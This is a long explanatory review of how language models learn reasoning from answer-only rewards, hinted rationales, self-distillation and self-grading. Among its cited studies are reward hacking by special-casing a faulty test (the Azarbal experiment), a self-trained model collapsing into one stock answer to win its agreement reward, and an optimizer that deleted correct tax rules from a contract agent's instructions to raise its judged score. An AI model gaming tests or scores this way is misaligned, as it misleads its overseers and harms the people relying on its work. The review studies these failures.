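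Schoolchildren use shortcuts like this. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors, describes pupils who don't understand double negatives but correctly answer −3 to (−8) − (−5), reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the result is negative. The same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. Two question types account for 71% of the cases in which flawed reasoning gives the right answer, because the misconception works only with certain numbers. A model trained only on subtractions of the first kind would never lose a reward for using the pupils' rule. The database agent is in the same position if it learns its faulty join from a quarter in which every order ships in one parcel.

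Memory can also act as a shortcut. Mang and colleagues had their model give only a final answer and looked at its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the test set, the right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had used a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems where its reasoning had other faults. This suggests that the model sometimes already has the answer from its original training text and writes the working as filler, though the team acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. A memorized answer would always be right on its own question but would not help the model with any other.

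Wen and colleagues accept that their premise can fail and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning. Their theorem also covers only the training questions, so it can't show that better reasoning carries over to new ones.

### Whether answer-only rewards improve the reasoning

Researchers disagree about how far the optimistic argument holds in practice. Part of the dispute concerns pass@*K*, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts is right. Earlier studies found that when *K* is large enough, a model without reinforcement learning catches up with the trained version. Some researchers concluded that the training teaches no new reasoning and only makes the model more likely to produce good solutions it could already reach.

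Wen and colleagues reply that many of the untrained model's extra successes are flukes. Their measure, CoT-Pass@*K*, counts an attempt only if its answer is right and another language model judges its reasoning to be sound. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its untrained version for every *K* up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2025 problems were published after the untrained model's data cutoff, so it could not have memorized them. The gap was less apparent on easier problems, and training brought no improvement on a test with many physics questions.

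The team also tracked its own training run. The share of correct answers reached through sound reasoning rose slowly from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found no such rise. As they trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, its accuracy steadily improved, but the share of its right answers that had flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that on a set of hard problems, the reasoning behind right answers remained poor throughout training. All three projects used language models to judge the reasoning, but the judges and problems differed, so their results aren't directly comparable.

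In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model needs its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at successive points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. If it barely changed, the model had effectively settled on its answer before it started writing. They also tested whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle-like tasks, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. After training, the model relied less on its reasoning on 19 of the tasks, and on 17 the other model was less able to work out the answer from that reasoning.

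On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. On the others, reasoning added 18 percentage points of accuracy. This helps reconcile the two sides. If a model's answer doesn't depend on its reasoning, sound and unsound rationales accompany right answers equally often, so α equals β and the theorem predicts no improvement. Few models can solve a hard competition problem without working through it, so on those problems sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often and is rewarded more often. Answer-only rewards probably improve reasoning on tasks where the right answer is hard to reach without it, and do little for it on other tasks.

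Yu and colleagues also found two remedies. On eight tasks where the model's answers had come to depend little on its reasoning, they first trained the model on traces from a stronger one. With the larger sets of traces, final accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%, and the model relied on its reasoning more. Adding a reward for either measure improved both measures without reducing accuracy. Neither remedy checks whether the steps are valid, so a model can still rely heavily on a clear but mistaken argument.

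### Checking each step

A more direct approach is to reject any rationale with a faulty step, even if its answer is right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reports that a grader trained on human judgments of individual steps was much more reliable on hard mathematics problems than one trained on final results. It also cites an earlier comparison on grade-school problems, where the two kinds of feedback led to similar final performance, so judging each step may not be worth the extra work on easy problems.

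Ding and colleagues built such a check into reinforcement learning. A right answer earns 1 if its reasoning is sound and 0 if its reasoning is flawed, while a wrong answer earns −1. The method compares each attempt with its group's average. While most attempts fail, the average is below 0, so training encourages flawed successes. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, the average rises above 0 and training starts to discourage them. The team had found that flawed successes help a weak model improve quickly but hold it back later. The method reduced the share of flawed successes and raised scores on three tests.

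Mang and colleagues instead wrote a marking scheme for each problem with help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and trained a small model to award marks from 0 to 10. Using these marks as the reward reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer and more detailed solutions. Of the right-answer solutions that received full marks, 17.6% were still unsound.

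One obstacle to checking reasoning is the computation it takes. Mang and colleagues estimate that scoring every step with Gemini would take about 200 calls per problem, for ten solutions of 20 steps each, while their marking scheme takes one. Ding and colleagues found strong checkers too slow to run during training, so they trained a four-billion-parameter checker.

When Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models check the physics solutions, the models on average identified the first false step in only 26% of the flawed ones. The best checker, Anthropic's Fable 5, flagged 73% of flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 4% of clean ones. The reference labels also involved judgment. When a panel of physicists and a separate debate between AI models each identified a faulty step, the steps matched only about half the time.

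Giving checkers the answer key helped them flag solutions with wrong answers, but there was no sign that it helped them find errors behind right ones. When the researchers falsely presented a solution's own wrong answer as the official one, the flagging rate fell by 66 percentage points. Checkers passed more than half of the solutions in which they had previously located the exact error. A developer who wants to catch unsound rationales should therefore hide the key from the checker, because every rationale that reaches this stage already has the key's answer.

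### Formal proof

Formal proof removes the need for judgment. The model writes its argument in a language such as Lean, and a program accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules. An invalid proof cannot pass, so β is zero and every proof the filter keeps is valid, even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

Before a proof checker can be used, someone must state the problem formally. In early 2025, Wang and colleagues described this translation as a significant challenge. Even a perfect checker verifies only a proof of the formal statement, so a mistranslated question can lead to a valid proof of something else. Strictness also reduces sensitivity, because the checker rejects good arguments that have small gaps. Zelikman and colleagues list the requirements of one earlier project with Lean, including many attempts per problem, a separately trained model to estimate progress,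 and a starting model already trained on mathematics.

A system can also combine formal proof with ordinary prose. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards a model separately for its verdict on a logical claim and for a proof that a program can check. If the model correctly judges a claim to be true but its proof fails, it earns only the verdict reward. The prose around the proof is not checked. A verdict of "unknown" earns no proof reward because there is nothing to prove.

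For many tasks, even the answer can't be checked automatically. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes training with such checks as limited to areas like mathematics and competitive programming. Formally proving every step is more demanding still. A proof checker could reject the database agent's faulty join only if someone had already written a formal rule that an order may ship in several parcels. Other questions, such as whether a dip in sales deserves an investigation, don't involve a theorem to prove.

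## Reasoning written with the answer in view

A filter can only choose among the traces a model writes. If the model never solves a question, none of its traces for that question pass, and self-training stalls on the questions the model most needs to learn. Developers get around this by giving the model help, such as the right answer, while it writes its reasoning. They then delete the help from the training example, so the model learns to write the same reasoning without it.

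### Rationalization in STaR

STaR adds a step for questions the model answered incorrectly, which Zelikman and colleagues called "rationalization". They marked the right option in the prompt and asked GPT-J again. One of their examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "(CORRECT)" printed beside "grocery cart". If the new rationale ended on the marked option, they added it to the training set with the mark removed from the question, as if GPT-J had found the rationale unaided.

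On CommonsenseQA, rationalization supplied examples for 8.5% of the training questions and raised the score by 3.7 percentage points, to 72.5%. It also let the model learn to add numbers of several lengths at once, and accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after a single round. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Rationalization supplied examples for just 0.5% of those questions, so GPT-J apparently could seldom write a calculation that reached the answer even when it was given the answer.

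In the notation of the paper, an unaided rationale comes from *p*(*r* | *x*), the model's distribution over rationales *r* given the question *x*. A rationalized one comes from *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*), which also depends on the answer *y*. In principle the second distribution is harmless. By Bayes' rule,

*p*(*r* | *x*, *y*) = *p*(*r* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) / *p*(*y* | *x*)

which is exactly what a developer would get by sampling unaided rationales for as long as necessary and keeping those that reach *y*. A perfect hint would only save time. But a hint in a prompt doesn't make a neural network apply Bayes' rule. The model writes whatever tends to follow a question with its answer attached, and that may be a kind of text it would almost never write while looking for the answer.

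When Khanna and colleagues trained their classifier of security alerts, they gave the model the label and asked it to explain it. The model often wrote something like "the answer is provided, and thus the correct answer is malicious". The team then wrote a more detailed prompt and had another language model keep only the explanations that read like independent analysis. This removes explanations that mention the label, but it can miss those that were built backwards from the label without mentioning it. Accuracy rose over the whole self-training run, but the run also included explanations written without the label, so the rise doesn't show what the ones written with it contributed.

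### A teacher that has read the solution

A newer method, self-distillation with privileged information, uses two copies of one model. The student copy reads only the question *x* and writes an answer. The teacher copy reads the question plus some extra context *c*, such as a worked solution, and goes through the student's answer token by token. At each position the teacher assigns probabilities to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. The quantity to minimise is

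Σₜ KL( π(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π(· | *x*, *c*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) )

where π is the model, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the student's text before position *t*, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. An answer key gives one verdict on a whole trace, whereas this teacher gives a correction at every token, which is why developers expected faster learning. Unlike in STaR, the student writes the text itself, and the help enters only through the scoring.

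In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) first examined how help changes a model's writing. They took 100 mathematics problems that a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved in between one-eighth and one-half of its attempts, and had the model answer them with different amounts of help. They counted how often its responses used ten words that tend to express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". The last column below divides the paper's average count of these words by its average response length.

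| Help in the prompt | Right answers | Length in tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with all its working | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on either 800 of its own unaided answers or 800 it had written with the full solution in view. Every answer in both sets was correct. On the 2024 AIME competition, the original model scored 54.8%. It scored 51.0% after training on the unaided answers and 20.2% after training on the aided ones. On MATH500, an easier test, training on the aided answers lowered its score from 92.2% to 65.5%.

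An answer key would accept every solution in both sets, those written with the answer in view and those written without it. If the hinted model had followed Bayes' rule, its solutions would also have looked much like the unaided ones, but they averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unaided ones about 12,000. The aided solutions seldom check their steps because the model already had the answer. A model that copies this style commits to its first idea on a new problem, where that idea may be wrong.

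The drop in accuracy could also come from missing steps, since the aided answers were a sixth as long. To test the role of doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for using any of the ten words, even when the answer was right. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though by less than under self-distillation. Suppressing doubt therefore seems to cause some of the harm. How much is unclear, because a model can express doubt in other words and because penalizing "check" may disrupt its reasoning in other ways.

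Scoring the student's own text didn't prevent the damage. With the full solution in the teacher's context, the AIME score fell by about 40%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it slightly. When the teacher copy slowly followed the student's changing weights, moving 5% of the way at each update, answers shortened faster and accuracy fell further than with a fixed teacher, because the teacher became more confident as the student did. Filtering out wrong answers would not catch this compounding, because it reinforces a manner of reasoning rather than a particular wrong answer.

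### What the solution adds to the harm

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested five "thinking" models, which try out, check and abandon ideas in long written working before they answer. After self-distillation with full solutions, all five scored lower on average across three sets of competition problems. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%. The least affected fell from 61.2% to 60.4%, which would mean little alone, but all three training runs for each model ended below its starting score.

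The paper's best evidence is a control experiment on the smallest model. When a larger model that couldn't see the solution replaced its teacher, the student improved to 39.2%. When that larger teacher could see the solution, the student ended at 35.0%, below its starting score. Both runs cut off training answers at 4,096 tokens, so the difference came from the solution, not from short training answers.

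Kaur and colleagues also looked at how the teachers scored individual words. In one answer that ended wrong, the larger teacher with the solution scored down the student's "But wait", even though reconsidering might have helped, and favoured the words that dismissed the doubt. In another answer, which ended right, it rated a self-correcting "but" about 330,000 times less probable than the student had. These are selected examples, but across the test answers, "wait" became about a third less frequent after training with the informed teacher and stayed nearly as frequent after training with the uninformed one. Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this caused the loss of accuracy.

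The loss appeared mainly when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because their reasoning was shorter. At 32,000 tokens or more, they usually did worse. A developer who tested only with short limits would have missed the loss. Showing the teacher only the final answer reduced performance less than showing it the whole solution.

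### Why early reports were favourable

Self-distillation had done well in earlier tests on science questions and programming. Kim and colleagues suggest that those tasks were narrow. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six types, and the programming test used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation. A model has little need to express uncertainty on familiar problems, so it loses little when it stops doing so. When they varied the number of mathematics problems in training, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with up to 128 problems but fell behind ordinary reinforcement learning at 512. It harmed performance on unfamiliar problems most when the training set was smallest.

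Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the programming test with half the problems held back. Self-distillation raised three models' scores on the training problems by about 17 or 18 percentage points, even on test cases that training hadn't used. On the problems held back, their scores fell by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. Training on any one of four sciences also lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7 to 17 points.

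They then tested whether showing the teacher the solution helped the student learn. The student, an eight-billion-parameter model, answered mathematics problems with its thinking mode off, while its teacher had thinking mode on. The student's average score on competition problems rose from 19.3% to 33.1% when the teacher was given the correct solution, to 33.2% when it was given the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% when it was given none. The student had evidently learned to work through problems at greater length, as the teacher did, and giving the teacher a solution reduced the improvement.

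With thinking mode on at test time, these students gained about two points, which seems to contradict Kaur and colleagues. But the students had written their training answers with thinking off. Kaur and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of their models, which kept its score when it trained with thinking off but lost six points with it on. Text written with thinking off has fewer places where the writer might backtrack, so a teacher has less to suppress. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that a model tuned to follow instructions may treat a known answer as a reason to reconsider and make targeted corrections.

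### Learning from an earlier attempt

Hidden help can also improve a model on mathematics. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model 20 attempts at each training problem. For most attempts, the prompt included the model's previous answer, the verdict on it and any error messages, but about every fifth attempt started afresh. They kept each prompt that led to a right answer. During training, the model acted as the student and answered with only the problem in its prompt. A second copy, the teacher, had one of the saved prompts in its context and scored the student's tokens.

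An eight-billion-parameter model with thinking off improved from 84.1% to 91.9% on a mathematics test. Chen and colleagues also had the model rewrite the correct answers from the same attempts as clean solutions that didn't mention the earlier tries. After fine-tuning on these solutions, the model scored 76.9%, down from the original 84.1%, although every rewritten solution was correct. The same fine-tuning improved results in programming and science, so the harm was specific to mathematics.

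Chen and colleagues suggest that the rewritten solutions pulled the student away from its own way of writing, whereas their method corrected text the student had produced. This can't be the whole explanation, because SDPO also scores the student's own text, and it lowered the mathematics score to 81.7% in the same comparison. SDPO is the kind of self-distillation that Kim and colleagues had tested.

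Another difference is that an SDPO teacher reads a successful solution, while this one reads the student's previous attempt and a verdict. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the field, proposes the rule that help is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. A teacher that knows only that the last attempt failed still has to solve the problem, so its probabilities reflect some uncertainty. Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 is closer to this case because, as Kaur and colleagues note, it puts only a short hint in the teacher's context.

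The rule isn't proven, however. For mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues also capped the size of each correction to keep answers from becoming drastically shorter. Some of the previous attempts may also have been right already. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the result doesn't resolve the concern about unfamiliar ones.

### Good outcomes from a bad instruction

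The hidden context need not contain an answer. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, hid a bad instruction. They gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, simple programming tasks with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by special-casing, that is, by returning the wrong output for that one input. They counted this as a hack. The procedure had three steps:

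1. Instruct the model to pass the tests even if it has to special-case, and collect its answers.
2. Remove every hack.
3. Train the model on what remains, with the instruction deleted.

Under the instruction, 28% of answers were hacks. To find honest ones, Azarbal and colleagues sampled ten answers per problem and filtered them with a language model. They then inspected the set by hand and caught two or three hacks the filter had missed, which left 146 honest programs. Training on these programs with the instruction removed made the model hack significantly more often on new tasks of the same kind, but keeping the instruction in the training examples made it hack less.

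The reasoning that preceded the programs probably explains the difference. Half of the traces mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one task, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. In its reasoning, the model considered adding a condition to get around the faulty test, put the idea off, and wrote the correct program. Training on such passages without the prompt instruction that elicited them teaches the model to bring up special-casing unprompted.

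The same 146 examples also increased hacking in GPT-4o. They reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but in both models by less than training with the instruction left in. The effect carries over to other models, so hidden traits in clean-looking data can't fully explain it. Azarbal and colleagues also report that their honest examples produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. A reader pointed out that this comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the ordinary training kept the bad instruction in its prompts and may have taught the model to hack only on request.

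The experiment covers one small programming dataset and a multiple-choice version of it. Nobody trained a model on the programs without the reasoning, so it is unclear whether the reasoning causes the effect. Azarbal and colleagues consider it almost certain that this mechanism is not why leading models hack today. Their result still shows that even when a filter classifies every outcome correctly, training on the examples it keeps can teach a model a tendency that doesn't appear in those outcomes.

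### When help teaches a skill

A model learns a skill from reasoning written with hidden help when the trace contains everything the model will need without that help. Addition in STaR is close to ideal because the working goes digit by digit, with each carry written out, and knowing the total doesn't make any of those steps unnecessary.

The same kind of help can teach the database agent unearned confidence. Suppose a developer tells the agent last quarter's true revenue and asks for a query that produces it. The agent tries joining orders to shipments, gets a total that is too high, and switches to a join that gives the right one. In its written trace, the agent presents the right join as obvious and includes no check for duplicated rows, because it could compare its result with the known total instead. After training on such traces, the agent will choose joins with just as little checking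 when nobody has supplied the total.

The risk is therefore greatest when finding an answer involves false starts, when new tasks differ from the training tasks, and when the help reveals most of the solution. It is smaller for routine tasks, and for help the model could also get after training, such as an error message from its last attempt.

A developer can measure the damage as Kim and colleagues did, by training one copy of the model on reasoning traces written with the answer in view and another on traces written without it, then testing both on unfamiliar problems, without help and with enough space to reason. This comparison requires correct traces written without the answer, so it can't be made on the questions rationalization was meant for, which the model never solves alone.

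## When the model grades its own reasoning

When a task has no answer key, a model can grade its own attempts, as the database agent did. But a model tends to miss its own mistakes when it grades. An agent that assumes every order ships in one parcel will write the faulty join, and the join will look correct when the agent checks the query under the same assumption.

### Shared mistakes

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap with questions about medical images. Six small open models answered the questions, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model had written them. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was, they found that every model favoured its own mistakes. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the judge had written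 it. A model that accepts half of other models' mistakes would accept between about 70% and 90% of its own.

Hiding the answer from the judge didn't solve the problem. When the models worked through a question from scratch, they repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79% of cases. Medical images are a hard test, because models accept wrong answers less often on general pictures.

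The pattern also holds for text. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve and grade problems from nine collections. Keeping only the answers a grader accepted improved accuracy least when a model graded itself and most when the grader came from a different model family. Better solvers also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that recent models benefit little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but in 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3. If they are right, the errors left in a finished answer are the ones the model's checking has already missed.

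Mistakes that the grader shares with the model do more harm than the same number of random ones. Suppose a model gets each question wrong half the time, its grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and training reproduces the mix of accepted answers. If the grader errs at random, each round divides the odds of a wrong answer by three, so the error rate falls to 25%, then 10%, then 4%.

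Now suppose the grader shares the model's misconception on 30% of the questions and accepts every wrong answer there, but rejects every wrong answer elsewhere. Averaged over all questions, its chance of accepting a wrong answer is still 30%. The first round removes all the errors on the other questions, which lowers the overall error rate to 16%. On the questions with the misconception, wrong answers pass more often than right ones (100% against 90%), so their share grows every round. After ten rounds the overall error rate is back up to 22%. Asking the grader several times and taking a vote would remove random mistakes but not these.

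### Rewarding the most common answer

A model can also grade itself by voting. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, built a training method on this idea:

1. Have the model write 32 solutions to a question whose answer nobody has supplied.
2. Group the solutions by final answer, and treat the most common answer as correct.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that ends on that answer and 0 to the rest.
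4. Update the model so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely, then repeat with new questions and the updated model.

The method relies on wrong attempts reaching different answers. There are many ways to get a problem wrong, so an answer that a model reaches repeatedly is more often right than one it reaches once. This assumption fails when a misconception leads many attempts to the same wrong answer.

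If a model gives one particular wrong answer to a question 50% of the time, the right answer 30%, and various other answers 20%, the wrong answer usually wins the vote. With 32 solutions, the right answer would win only about one time in twelve. When the wrong answer wins, the average reward is about 0.5. Solutions that gave it score about half a point above average and all others about half a point below, so the update makes the right answer less likely.

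He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for this. If *p* is the current probability of the winning answer, the update pulls it toward

*p*′ = *p*e^(1/β) / (*p*e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

where β sets how firmly training holds the model to its previous version. The odds of the winning answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β), and all other answers shrink in proportion. With a factor of 2, and the wrong answer winning each time, the example develops as follows:

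| Updates | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | 89% | 7% | 4% |
| 5 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

With an answer key, the same ten updates would have raised the probability of the right answer from 30% to 99.8%. When the model grades itself, the average reward climbs from 0.5 to nearly 1, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

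Real updates move only part of the way toward *p*′, which slows the process without changing its direction. He and colleagues prove that the winning answer's probability converges to 1 as long as the same answer keeps winning and each update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for whichever answer the model initially favours, right or wrong.

Training reinforces the most common answer just as effectively when that answer is right, which is why the method can work. Suppose that training on one question didn't affect the model's answers to others, although in practice it does. If the vote picks the right answer on 60% of questions, accuracy should then approach 60%, even if single attempts began at 40%. The vote's initial accuracy would be the limit, and training would never make the model worse overall than it was at the start, as long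 as the vote was initially more accurate than single attempts.

### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen math model on three collections of problems and tested it on recent American competitions. At its best, the self-graded model scored about twice as high as before training. On two of the collections, its peak score essentially matched that of a model trained with the true answers.

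The third collection, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. Scores there at first rose about as fast as with an answer key, peaked after 400 to 600 updates at roughly three-quarters of the score eventually reached with the answer key, and then fell steeply. As they fell, the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped, and its outputs moved sharply away from those of the original model. The outputs had become near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

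This behaviour earns the maximum reward because if all 32 solutions give the same answer, they all agree with the majority, even if the answer has nothing to do with the question. The model only has to learn one habit, which is rewarded on every problem, whereas solving the problems takes thousands of separate pieces of reasoning. The flaw planted in the checker, which made it accept any answer containing "python", led to a similar collapse.

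For a while, the grading improves along with the answers. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model directly on a test set without using the set's correct answers, a vote among the trained model's solutions was somewhat more accurate than a vote among the original model's. Better answers can therefore produce better labels for the next round. The improvement was small, though, and nothing in the reward ensures that the answers the solutions agree on are correct.

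The same project tested three ways to avoid the collapse. The first was to stop training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to spot the peak. 1% of DAPO was enough. The second was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO, which can be chosen without an answer key by how often the model's solutions agree. The model showed no collapse in three passes through these problems. The third was to have the original model vote once on every problem and use those answers as fixed labels. Training stayed stable, and the results were close to the best from the changing vote. Because the fixed labels differ from problem to problem, they remove the reward for giving one answer to everything. They don't help with the 50%–30% question, where the original model's vote is already wrong.

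He and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with five kinds of self-reward, including several that reward confidence instead of agreement. Tuning delayed the fall, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 updates. The number of training problems mattered more than tuning. With 128 or fewer, the model settled on its answers and kept them, but with 512 or more it collapsed.

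The most surprising result came from training on 32 problems for which nearly every initial vote was wrong. The model grew more certain of its wrong answers to them, yet its scores on two competitions improved. It had apparently learned a general tendency to commit to its favoured answer, which helps on new problems wherever that answer is right. Training can thus make a wrong answer to one problem permanent without causing errors on others.

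Success also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a mathematics-specialized model improved with majority voting, while a general three-billion-parameter model made gains on science questions but collapsed after 500 updates. Specialization isn't strictly necessary, since Shafayat and colleagues saw mostly the same pattern of gains and collapse in a general model with 14 billion parameters. But the majority answer has to be right often enough at the start, and Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority. One response, *RESTRAIN*, penalizes overconfident solutions and questions with little agreement instead of only rewarding the most common answer.

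### Two accounts of self-improvement

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe what a self-grader can contribute with a quantity called the generation-verification gap. Let *J*(*f*) be the accuracy of a model *f*, and let *g* be the model that grades its answers. Weighting each answer by its grade gives a new distribution of answers, *f*[*w*(*û*_*g*)], where *û*_*g* is the grade and *w* turns grades into weights. The gap is the difference in accuracy:

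gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*û*_*g*)]) − *J*(*f*)

If the grader only accepts or rejects answers, the gain from grading is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, which is what Lu and colleagues measured. One round of training can raise accuracy by at most about this much, because the model learns to imitate the accepted answers.

By this definition, if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the gap is zero even with a perfect grader. If the model usually gives the wrong answer and also favors it when grading, the gap is negative. In the 50%–30% example, the vote accepts only wrong answers, so accuracy falls from 30% to 0 and the gap is −30 points. An average over many questions can hide this. If a vote takes two questions from 60% to 100% and a third from 30% to 0, the average gap is about 17 points, even though the model now always gets the third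 question wrong.

Song and colleagues measured the gap on mathematics problems. The smallest models had no gap. In models that had one, it fell to about zero within a few rounds of self-training, and their answers became less varied. Models with more pretraining closed a larger share of the distance to perfect accuracy, which suggests that self-grading might improve with scale. The trend may not continue, because Song's team tested older model families with no fine-tuning after pretraining, and Lu and colleagues found no such benefit in newer reasoning models.

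Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from a puzzle. A model that learns only from itself can't gain information it didn't have, so how can it improve? Their answer is that a model may recognize a good response more easily than it can produce one. Training can then make the model produce what it already rates highly, a process they call sharpening. A sharpened model π̂ approximately satisfies

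π̂(*x*) ≈ argmax_*y* *r*_self(*y* | *x*; π_base)

Here π_base is the original model, and *r*_self is a score for response *y* to question *x*, computed using only the original model. The simplest version is log π_base(*y* | *x*), the log-probability that the original model gives the whole response. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the response with the highest log-probability out of 50 often beat the model's usual answer. Majority voting works similarly, scoring each answer by its share of the vote.

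If a model rates a consistent error above the right answer, sharpening should make the model certain of that error. He et al. observed this when they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence. On 22 of the problems, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. Its answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

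Neither definition explains why a model would end up giving one answer to every question. In the sharpening formula, the score always comes from π_base, so an answer that the original model scored very low stays a poor choice. In the training that collapsed, the score came from a vote that changed along with the model, so once the model began to give a stock answer more often, the vote shifted toward that answer too. This fits the finding that fixed labels kept training stable.

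### How close self-grading comes to an answer key

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared self-grading with grading against an answer key on knights-and-knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from what each person says. The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and then tested on puzzles with up to eight. In each round of self-grading, a model wrote several solutions, judged each one repeatedly, discarded those where its verdicts were too divided, and learned to prefer the solutions it had accepted over those it had rejected.

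The version of Google's Gemma 3 with four billion parameters improved in every variant, but never caught up with training on true verdicts:

| Training of the four-billion-parameter model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round of self-grading | 40.7% |
| Revising solutions after its own feedback | 42.2% |
| Repeated rounds | 44.1% |
| Easy puzzles first, then harder ones | 44.8% |
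| Answer key | 53.3% |

After one round of self-grading, a second self-graded round brought the model to 43.3% at most, while a second round graded with the answer key brought it to 53.2%. The model could evidently still learn from its own solutions when they were graded correctly. Requiring stronger agreement among its verdicts in the second round didn't help, which would be expected if the remaining mistakes were consistent.

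The gains depended on model size. A model with one billion parameters improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%, but one with 12 billion reached 52.8% by revising its solutions after its own feedback, compared with 53.6% using the answer key. Self-grading can therefore come close to an answer key when a capable model works on small, self-contained puzzles. Every statement in such a puzzle can be checked against a proposed solution, which most questions don't allow. On broader reasoning tests, Qi and colleagues found only modest gains and sometimes losses. They also ran only a few rounds, so the plateau doesn't rule out a later collapse like the one Shafayat and colleagues saw.

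### An optimizer that deleted correct rules

Wrong grades can also change an agent's written instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running agents that review contracts. One language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions, and another judged the agent's work. The system kept rewrites that improved the score.

In one case, software that turned human reviewers' feedback into labels looked for a particular piece of text. If it didn't find that text, it marked the contract as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. It therefore marked as compliant an agreement that lacked legally required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm. To correct the supposed false alarm, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from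 the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at reviewing contracts.

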